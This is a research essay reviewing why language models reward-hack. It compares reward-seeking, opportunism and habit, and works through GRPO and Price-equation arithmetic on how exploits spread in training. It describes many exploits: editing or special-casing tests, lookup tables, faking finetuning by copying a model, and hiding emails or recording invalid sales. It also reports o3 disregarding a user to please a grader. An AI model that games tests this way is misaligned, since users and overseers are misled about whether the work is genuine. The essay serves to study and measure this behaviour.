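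Existing evidence on how models respond to instructions does not clearly separate a drive for reward from a stubborn habit. o3 cheated despite METR's instruction not to, which fits either explanation. Kouremetis's strict prompt worked better, but a reward-seeker that believed the prompt's warning about failure would also have stopped cheating.

The terminal version, in which a model wants reward for its own sake, is easier to test than the instrumental version, in which it wants reward as a means to later influence. A model with the terminal drive should accept a convincing offer of reward for a harmful act, so repeated refusals would be evidence against that version. A model that wants later influence would have reason to refuse, as an honest model would, so its good behaviour under observation would reveal little about its motive. Researchers would need to change its beliefs about who is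 watching or examine its internal activity.

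## The case that hacking is opportunism or narrow habit

Two other explanations of reward hacking don't assume that the model has a general drive for reward. On the opportunism view, the model is trying to do the task the prompt seems to describe. It treats the tests as the clearest statement of that task, and a more capable model finds more ways to pass them. On the narrow-habit view, training strengthens particular routines in particular settings, and the model doesn't ever have to think about reward.

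Both views can explain why a model would special-case the wrong test in the date-function task. An opportunistic model does it because passing the tests looks like the job, while a model with a habit does it because special-casing worked on similar problems in training. New information, such as a clearer request, should change what the opportunistic model does but may not change what the habitual one does.

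### Opportunism

Greater ability could explain much of the rise in hacking, since earlier models could not have carried out many recent exploits, regardless of their tendency to hack. Nishimura-Gasparian's *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which METR asked o1-preview to make a finetuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy a reference model and add random noise to its weights to simulate the effect of finetuning. This exploit requires knowledge of what finetuning does to weights. The essay does not treat ability as the whole explanation, and it leaves open whether hacking keeps increasing once a model can carry out the exploit.

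Opportunism also fits the many cases where the rules were unclear. In a cybersecurity exercise, for example, the model is supposed to break into systems, which would be unacceptable almost anywhere else. METR suggests that models may see its tasks as a kind of game where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. A model that saw them this way could sincerely disapprove of cheating and still hack.

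If unclear requests cause hacking, clearer ones should reduce it. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on programming problems whose tests required two different outputs for the same input. A program could pass only through a trick, such as counting how often the tests had called it and changing its answer. When the loosest prompt told the model to follow the written specification and pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. When the strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to pass one, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original, solvable problems.

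One of the other prompts is harder for the opportunism view to explain. The task was only to write a function that met the specification, and the prompt mentioned the tests only to forbid changing them. Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time. They apparently treated passing the tests as the goal even without being told to. Wording also mattered less on larger, more realistic software tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

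Misunderstanding cannot explain every case, since o3 told METR that one of its own plans went against the user's intention. BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, published similar evidence in a small replication after a project sprint in December 2025. On one of METR's tasks, o3 hacked in all ten runs, according to a model acting as judge. Stating that o3 had to train a model and was not allowed to copy the reference did not reduce the hacking, but a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification cut it to three runs in ten.

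Even with so few runs, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A merely confused model should have responded to the explanation, but o3 responded to the threat. This leaves a weaker form of opportunism, in which the model knows the user wants something else but falls back on passing the test when it sees no honest way to succeed.

### When giving up scores nothing

Outcome scoring rewards falling back in this way. Suppose a grader awards one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so even a 5% chance scores better on average than stopping. Checking the guess against the conditions in the problem improves the odds.

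The result changes if a wrong answer loses *c* points. The expected score of a guess is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, so the model scores higher on average by stopping instead of guessing whenever *p* is below *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 1, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

The science problems that Ren and colleagues studied show this pattern. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing and checking a candidate. Shortcuts were particularly common on problems with short answers that were easy to verify, and weaker models were more likely to take them when they could not solve the problem. On the difficult mathematics set, the instruction to avoid shortcuts and permission to abstain raised the share of declined answers from zero to 27.3%. Because the experiment changed both at once, it is unclear how much of the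 effect came from the permission.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) separates "task gaming", which means cheating on a task described in the prompt, from behaviour that scores highly under a badly specified training reward. It argues that persistence learned under correct rewards could turn into task gaming when a model meets a task it cannot solve, so a finished model's cheating does not prove that its developers rewarded cheating. The essay offers this explanation as speculation about the leading models, but the guessing calculation makes it plausible.

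If models cheat because they have no acceptable alternative, giving them one should reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues let models end a run by submitting a message that flagged the task for a human. On the larger software tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The result suggests that many of these hacks were a last resort. It doesn't rule out a drive for reward, because a reward-seeking model might also have used the flag if it expected flagging to score well. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which is easier to explain if that model's cheating was partly habitual.

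### Narrow habits

A model could develop a habit of skipping difficult tests. Suppose that in some training environments, a program still passes if one of its tests is labeled "skip". In a few attempts, the model adds this label to a test that keeps failing, and those attempts score well. Training then makes the model more likely to add the label in similar situations. After enough repetitions, it routinely labels difficult tests "skip".

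This model doesn't need a concept of a grader. It might keep skipping tests after a user explained that skipped tests count as failures, or in a project where nobody would ever run the tests. A reward-seeking model would stop once it believed that skipping lost points. The habit also wouldn't help the model with an unfamiliar exploit, such as an answer file left in its working folder.

The methods that models use to cheat offer some evidence of habit. In ImpossibleBench's larger software tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 divided theirs among editing the tests, special-casing them, redefining how the program compares values, and keeping a record of earlier calls, with each method accounting for more than 14%. Relying mainly on one method looks more like habit, whereas using several looks more like a search for whatever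 will work. But editing the tests is also the most obvious exploit when a model has permission to change the files, so an opportunistic model might choose it every time.

Making the tests read-only was particularly effective at reducing hacking by Claude Opus 4.1. The model may have had no other way to hack, or it may have kept editing the tests to no effect, because Zhong and colleagues undid any edits before scoring.

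Habits may also be specific to particular settings. *RL creates split personas* argues that reinforcement learning pushes a model to behave consistently only where consistency helps with the task. METR thinks its tests are probably more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than those where they train models to follow instructions. A model could therefore learn to exploit tests in settings that reward high scores and behave well in ordinary conversation, without a single aim that explains both behaviors.

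Some models seem to learn hacking as a narrower habit than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers had trouble producing hacking in Qwen 3 models through reinforcement learning, and suspect that these models tend not to carry hacking from one coding problem to another. In supervised finetuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

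### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner gave the narrow-habit view its main theoretical support in 2022, when he argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained model. He did not expect reinforcement learning to produce models that reliably prefer reward to completing the task when they can get only one.

The argument starts from the premise that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to a rewarded action, and that nothing in this process gives the model the aim of obtaining more reward. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button each time an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, which were for recognising rubbish and picking it up.

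Thoughts about reward can grow stronger only if they already influence the AI's actions. Turner saw no reason to expect such thoughts early in training. An AI that works in a blue room has no more reason to act on thoughts about reward than on thoughts about the colour of the walls.

The AI may eventually learn what the button does, but Turner argued that by then it will care about putting rubbish away. It can foresee that if it pressed the button, that would train it to press buttons instead, so it will leave the button alone.

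Turner also rejected the inference that a process which selects for high reward must produce a model whose goal is reward. Such a process selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish being in the bin when the task is to throw it away. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness without producing organisms whose main aim is genetic fitness.

For language models, the weakest part of this argument is the claim that thoughts about reward arrive too late. A language model has already been trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before its outcome-based training begins. While attempting the date function, it might reason that the grader probably checks leap years. If that attempt scores well, training strengthens the reasoning about the grader along with the code. Through the mechanism that Turner describes, the model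 can thus come to aim at passing the grader.

Turner accepted this point in 2025. He had noted in the original essay that he had not analysed language models. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did then, but still predicts that it will not emerge spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

There is evidence that the necessary thoughts occur. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about how its tasks were rewarded, graded or overseen over part of its capabilities-focused training. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from a late checkpoint of o3 in which a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how common such reasoning is.

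The button argument also applies poorly to everyday hacks. A model can special-case a test without taking control of its own reward or foreseeing any change to its goals, so it has less reason to hold back than the AI with the button.

Turner's point about selection has held up better. Passing the tests earns the reward even when a test is faulty, so selection on scores alone cannot favour a model that pursues reward over one that aims only to make the tests pass.

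Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Turner classifies hard-coding test outputs as specification gaming, and his prediction is about models that try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the reward function. A model that studies its grader closely but never tampers with the reward function could be reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it without contradicting Turner's prediction.

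### Habits copied from examples

A model can also pick up a habit by imitation. Developers often use the outputs of one model as supervised finetuning data for the next, and those outputs carry the first model's quirks with them. (Google DeepMind traces most of the safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models to pretraining and SFT.)

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit to a training reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The reward was meant to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

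The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI later found many such mentions in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but goblins appeared more often in its outputs than in GPT-5.4's.

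This history can be explained without assuming that the model wanted reward or goblins. The case is only an analogy for test special-casing, because the reward scored style rather than a checkable result. But special-casing could spread in the same way if developers reused solutions that contained it. The case is also evidence against assuming that habits stay narrow, because this one appeared well outside the setting where it was rewarded.

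### Predictions that separate the views

Researchers can create situations in which the opportunism, narrow-habit and reward-seeking views lead to different expectations.

| Situation | Opportunism | Narrow habit | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt forbids exploiting the test | Hacking falls sharply if the instruction is clear | Hacking changes little | Hacking falls if the model expects the grader to enforce the rule |
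| The model may decline the task | It declines when it finds no honest solution | It mostly follows its usual routine | It declines if it expects that to score better than a hack |
| No grader is in sight | It does what the user seems to want | It repeats the routine in familiar settings, even to no purpose | It has no approval to pursue, unless it suspects a hidden grader |
| The exploit is trivially easy | Weaker models use it at least as often as stronger ones | It uses the exploit only if it resembles one that training rewarded | It uses even an unfamiliar exploit if it expects a higher score |

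These predictions describe pure cases, and a real model may be a mixture. GPT-5's hacking rate fell to 1% under the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt, which fits opportunism well. In BlueDot's replication, o3 ignored a clear rule but responded to a threat of disqualification, which fits reward-seeking better. An opportunist could behave the same way, though, if it took the threat as a new condition for passing. Training may also have taught a model a separate habit of obeying prohibitions, in which case a drop in hacking would not rule out the narrow-habit view.

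It is difficult to hide the grader convincingly. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. But a model can hardly satisfy a contradictory test it cannot see, so the drop is weak evidence of what the model was inclined to do. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can also be wrong about whether a grader is present. If it suspected one in every programming task, it would keep exploiting tests even when this brought no benefit, and an observer could easily mistake this for a habit.

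Easy exploits test opportunism more cleanly because they take no skill. Suppose a developer leaves the answers in a file that every model can open. A more capable model is no better at using the file, and it needs the file less because it can solve more of the tasks honestly. If models used the file more often after outcome-based training, greater ability could not be the reason. A related open question, listed in Nishimura-Gasparian's essay, is how often models hack tasks they could have solved normally. Frequent hacking on such tasks would be hard to describe as a last resort.

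## How one pass-or-fail reward can raise skill and exploits together

A single reward for passing can strengthen honest methods and exploits at the same time. The arithmetic of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, shows how. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the grader scores each one. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

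### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the date function. One is a correct general function, one is a lookup table, and both pass. The other six fail. The average score is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, so the advantages are:

- for each pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for each failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The general function and the lookup table both get +1.73, so training strengthens both the reasoning about leap years that produced the function and the copying of expected outputs that produced the table. If one of the six failures included an honest report of the fault, it gets the same −0.58 as the rest.

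The size of the push depends on how many attempts pass.

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (no failures) |

The lookup table gets +2.65 if the problem is so hard that nothing else passes, but only +0.38 if the problem is easy enough that six honest attempts also pass. When all eight pass, the model learns nothing from the problem. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the numbers but not their order.

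### Selection over several rounds

A simplified model of training shows how quickly an exploit can spread. In each round we keep only the attempts that pass, and the next round's attempts have the same mix as the ones we kept. At the start, 2% of attempts are exploits, and exploits pass 90% of the time.

| Share of attempts that are exploits | Honest attempts pass 20% of the time | Honest attempts pass 80% of the time | Honest pass rate rises: 20%, 50%, 80% |
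|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| After round 1 | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| After round 2 | 29% | 3% | 14% |
| After round 3 | 65% | 3% | 16% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by the exploit pass rate divided by the honest pass rate. Exploits spread faster on the hard task, where that factor is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, than on the easy task, where it is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. As the last column shows, their growth slows as skill improves. If honest attempts passed more than 90% of the time, exploits would start to decline.

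On the hard task, the overall pass rate also rises, from 21% to 66%, although honest attempts still pass only 20% of the time. A developer who tracked only the training score would see it triple and might conclude that the model had become much better at programming.

Ren and colleagues found that models take more shortcuts on harder problems, which is consistent with this explanation. It is weak support, though, since a trained model might take a shortcut simply because it can't solve the problem.

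The exploit in the example becomes more common because it sometimes occurs and passes more often than the alternatives. This can happen even if the model does not want reward. An argument that training creates a general drive for reward must also explain why training would favour one aim over many separately strengthened exploits.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that relates natural selection to the change in a trait's average value between generations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a language model in training. Here a trait is any property that can be scored for a prompt and a response, such as flattery, length or the use of a lookup table.

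Let *s* be the trait score of a response, and *T* the average of *s* over everything the model might write. An update changes the probability of each response from *P* to *P*′. Let *w* = *P*′/*P*, so a response that becomes twice as likely has *w* = 2. Since probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, the average of *w* is 1. (This assumes that the update gives no probability to a response that had none before.)

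Writing E for an average over the model's responses before the update, and *s*′ for the trait score after it, the change in the average trait is

Δ*T* = E[*w s*′] − E[*s*]

because weighting the old responses by *w* gives the new distribution. Replacing *s*′ with *s* + Δ*s* gives

Δ*T* = E[*w s*] − E[*s*] + E[*w* Δ*s*]

Since the average of *w* is 1, the first two terms are the covariance of *w* and *s*, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. So

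Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w* Δ*s*]

The covariance is the selection term. We can check it against the first round of the hard task above, scoring an exploit as 1 and an honest attempt as 0. In that round, 21.4% of attempts pass, so the average *w* of exploits is 0.9/0.214 ≈ 4.21. The covariance is then 0.02 × 4.21 − 0.02 ≈ 0.064, which matches the rise from 2% to 8.4%.

The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait score of the same response. It is always zero for traits visible in the text, such as whether the response uses a lookup table, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission matters for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because training can change how the model represents a concept, and the same text can then produce a different score.

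Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training changes it through this reshuffling of probability. They compare it to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared within a few generations when a Soviet geneticist bred foxes only for tameness. They distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the reward. The lookup table is a hack because it causes the pass. A habit of opening the test files before writing any code might be a hitchhiker, if careful solutions and lookup tables both tend to begin that way. Such a habit could spread even if every test were sound.

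Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

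They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test by the end. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance. The estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

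This is a good demonstration that rewarding correct answers can teach a model to defer to suggestions. But when the suggestions are usually right, following them is a way to get correct answers, so the deference is closer to a shortcut than to a by-product that doesn't help earn the reward.

In the third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model with 2 billion parameters during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. They chose the features by how strongly each correlated with reward before training. They trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, which made the transmission term zero. Features that started with a positive correlation generally grew, and those with a negative correlation generally shrank. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The predicted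 and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

The equation is true by definition, so the close fit shows only that its terms can be estimated accurately from samples. Calculating *w* requires the model from both before and after the update, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for training, not forecast it. After an update, a developer can use it to attribute a rise in lookup tables to selection, but can't use it to predict whether lookup tables will spread.

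### Forecasting which behaviours will grow

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to make such forecasts while training a 501-billion-parameter model. The forecast requires two measurements of a behaviour from the checkpoint at the end of supervised finetuning. The behaviour's prevalence *π* is the share of attempts that show it. Its selective advantage *g* is how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group.

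The equation follows from how GRPO works. Attempts that show the behaviour have an average advantage of *g*(1 − *π*), which shrinks as the behaviour becomes common and pulls the group's average up. They make up a share *π* of all attempts, so their combined push is proportional to *gπ*(1 − *π*). The alternatives receive an equal push in the opposite direction. If *L* is the logarithm of the behaviour's odds, and *k* is a constant for the training recipe, then

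d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*kgπ*(1 − *π*)

Behaviours with positive *g* grow, those with negative *g* shrink, and those with *g* near zero stay at the level that finetuning gave them.

In the three-round example, the odds of an exploit grew by the same factor however rare it was. Here, given the same *g*, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in 2% of attempts change about 13 times more slowly than those of a behaviour that appears in half of them. A rare exploit could therefore go almost unnoticed for much of a training run and then spread quickly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also stresses the model's starting point, and lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among its three main ideas.

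Reflection AI fitted the constant on a single run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on how well the starting checkpoint could do over many attempts.

Those 318 runs tested only predictions of reward. With the same constant, Reflection AI also predicted whether certain misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and it used these predictions to design filters and changes to the reward. Its examples are habits of style, such as heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting. It is unclear whether the method would work as well for test exploits, because an exploit's advantage depends on how often honest attempts pass. That rate changes during training, so a measurement from the start may soon be out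 of date.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They hope such measurements will give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that are now mostly qualitative. One such argument is over whether training favours reward-seeking.

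Developers have a practical reason to care about these dynamics. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) accepts that badly specified rewards are part of the problem, but argues that this diagnosis offers little advice beyond improving the rewards. It proposes also studying the dynamics of reward hacking, including when and why hacks emerge.

### A race between skill and bluffing

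*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how growing skill competes with an exploit. In one of its tasks, a model must judge whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. If it answers "correct", nothing checks the claim, so it always earns the reward by calling a buggy function correct.

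Suppose the bluff gets a reward of *b* and a valid counterexample gets *r*. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, an honest attempt gets an average reward of *pr*. In any group that contains both bluffs and honest attempts, training favours the honest attempts if *pr*/*b* is above 1, so the simplest prediction is that honest attempts will survive training under that condition.

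Under an ordinary pass-or-fail grader, an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward, so *r* equals *b* and the ratio is *p*. An exploit that always works therefore keeps its advantage until honest attempts always pass. Real exploits sometimes fail too, and then the comparison is between the two pass rates, as in the selection example.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on small models in seven conditions. Two used Python functions and one used school mathematics, where the sure payoff was for "I don't know". The other four used logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. There, the model could collect the sure payoff by claiming that the statement followed, without proving it. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as at most 20% honest verdicts on the items where bluffing was possible.

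Honest attempts also survived in some runs slightly below 1. In these runs, bluffing earned more reward at first, and honest attempts became rarer. But among honest attempts, the checker rewarded only the valid ones, so those that remained got better. If *p* rose far enough before honest attempts disappeared, they became more common again.

To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Honest attempts earned the same average reward under both at the start, but improving did not raise the reward under the lottery. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. On the easier logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.95, the success rate of honest attempts rose from 77% to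 about 86% under the checker. Nearly all of the rise came from better attempts rather than from the model giving up on puzzles it could not do.

The margin for such recoveries was narrow. On the same puzzles, runs at 0.80 collapsed, one of two runs at 0.93 survived, and all four at 0.95 survived. For harder puzzles at 0.92, the researchers recorded in advance a prediction that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of recovering. None of the three checked runs recovered.

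The outcome also depends on items where the bluff's verdict is right. When a model learns to answer "Correct" for correct functions, it becomes more likely to give that answer for buggy ones too. This effect is strongest early in training, before the model has settled on the right answer for the correct functions, so runs slightly above the threshold became less honest before they recovered. After ten steps at a ratio of 1.25, one Python model called only 26% of buggy functions buggy. When it trained on buggy functions alone, the figure was 92%, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct function buggy.

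Setting the reward for honest verdicts too high did similar damage. At a ratio of 3, both Python models ended up calling about half of the correct functions buggy. Starting with a high reward and then cutting it worked better, at least in the logic puzzles. One model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then for another 100 at 0.95, and it stayed at least 89% honest after the cut. Models that trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before they recovered.

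These thresholds don't apply directly to standard GRPO, because Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing by it would lower the threshold on the easier puzzles to *r* = *b*. They also used small models and created the loophole deliberately. Even so, the lottery comparison is strong evidence that improving skill can rescue honest behaviour.

The models that collapsed on the easier puzzles still encoded which statements followed from the rules. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92–99% of the time. Training had changed what the models reported, a change in disposition more than in capability.

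### Does training create skill or amplify it?

All of these calculations start with a behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. If reinforcement learning can only make existing behaviours more common, then the model must show both the better reasoning and the exploits, however rarely, before this training begins.

Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) began the dispute over skill with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models find solutions more reliably but did not give them new kinds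 of reasoning.

Training can raise a model's average success on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second never. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

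One reply in 2025 was that a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer by luck or bad reasoning, particularly in mathematics, where the answer is often a small whole number. Wen and colleagues proposed counting only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, and on that measure the trained models kept an advantage at large *k*. Others suspected that the training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They found that it solved some tasks the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

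The two sides probably disagree less than they seem to, because making a model more reliable at small steps can produce long solutions that the original model would practically never write. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. It will solve problems with only three such steps one time in eight, often enough to learn from them. If that training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, without teaching it any new steps, the model will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time, which for any user is a new ability.

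Reflection AI's experience in 2026 gives some support to both positions. In its forecasts, the company assumes that reward levels off at what the starting checkpoint can achieve over many attempts. But its model's capabilities kept improving as it put more computing power into reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau after more than 100 million attempts. The limit set by the starting checkpoint may therefore rise during a long run, even if it holds during a short one.

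Reflection AI ran into this limit when it trained the model to decline factual questions it could not answer. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. But the model almost never declined, so there was nothing to reinforce. The company first had to finetune it on examples, two-thirds of which were refusals to guess. Reinforcement learning then taught the model when to decline. Afterwards it gave fewer wrong answers but no more correct ones, because the training had not taught it new facts.

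### Where the first exploits come from

A model also has to try an exploit before reward can reinforce it, and EleutherAI had trouble getting models to start. Its researchers gave Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters coding problems whose graders had known weaknesses, and the problem descriptions included hints for working out those weaknesses. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

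EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the scores from a weak grader and a secure one. In one example run, that gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even so, the gap overstates the hacking, since it includes many genuine but faulty attempts that passed because the weak grader had too few tests.

The finetuning experiments suggest that models did not lack the ability to find exploits. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of exploits of 13 other kinds when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, so the models differed much more in their tendency to exploit than in their ability. Finetuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

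This result leaves open whether Qwen models could learn to hack from reward alone, because EleutherAI had the resources for only fairly small models and limited training. If an exploit turns up in one attempt in 10,000, a group of eight attempts will contain it less than 0.1% of the time, and a short run may never reinforce it. A run of 100 million attempts on suitable tasks would produce it about 10,000 times. Scale may help explain why the OpenAI model that Baker and colleagues studied discovered exploits that spread to nearly every training environment.

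A developer can also supply the first exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also pass by tampering with the test. Researchers can check the puzzle's answer separately, so they can tell a genuine solution from a hack with certainty. When just 1% of the supervised finetuning examples contained hacks, the model learned to hack, and reinforcement learning then amplified the behaviour.

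Developers who finetune a new model on an older model's solutions could easily contaminate the data with lookup tables, because lookup tables can pass the tests used to filter those solutions. Two developers could then run the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks and get very different rates of hacking, because one had a few more lookup tables in the finetuning data.

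## Does hacking rise because of the training or because the model is more able?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more able and may also change what it tends to do, so a rise in hacking after training could come from either. To separate the two effects, researchers need comparisons that hold one of them fixed.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What more hacking would show |
|---|---|---|
| One model before and after training | The starting model | Training raised hacking, directly or by adding skill |
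| The same, with an exploit that takes no skill | Whether the model can carry out the exploit | Training changed what the model chooses |
| Two models with equal success but different training | Ability, as far as the tasks measure it | The difference in training matters |
| Two training runs with different graders | Starting ability and amount of training | The weaker grader taught the model to hack |
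| One model with more time to reason | Training | Extra ability is enough |

### Four models before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made the broadest before-and-after comparison. Many of their eight settings use exploits that need little skill, so that they could compare weak and strong models' tendency to hack.

| Setting | What counts as a hack | What the hack takes |
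|---|---|---|
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output | Code that also passes the sound tests |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty | Many steps with command-line tools |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale | A few simple commands |
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link more often from angry customers | Leaving out a link |
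| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant | One word |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score best | Picking an option |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward | Picking an option |

The four pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo-3 32B, whose training recipe is published. The later model in each pair hacked more often. The smallest relative increase was 32%, in the OLMo pair, and the next smallest was 56%, in the DeepSeek pair. The largest was 170%, which means the later model hacked 2.7 times as often as the earlier one.

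Averaged across the models, hacking rose in seven of the eight settings. The average relative rise was 301% in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and 43% in the other five.

The 301% figure is harder to interpret because a model can only hack if it is capable enough. In the programming settings, it has to pass the sound tests as well as the wrong one. Suppose a model passes the sound tests on 20% of problems before training and 80% afterwards, and special-cases the wrong test on half of those problems both times. Its hacking rate rises from 10% to 40%, a 300% increase, even though its tendency to special-case has not changed. The data entry setting has the same problem, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to reach the empty file.

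Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that hacking may also have risen so much on coding tasks because developers train these models heavily on code. Both this explanation and the one based on greater ability predict that hacking would rise most in coding, as it did.

The multiple-choice settings avoid the problem because any model can pick an option. Hacking rose in seven of the eight settings, so it rose in at least one of the two multiple-choice settings. In the revealed-score setting, the prompt states which answer will score best, so the model doesn't have to work out anything about the grader. A more able model is also more likely to know the right answer there, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from ignorance.

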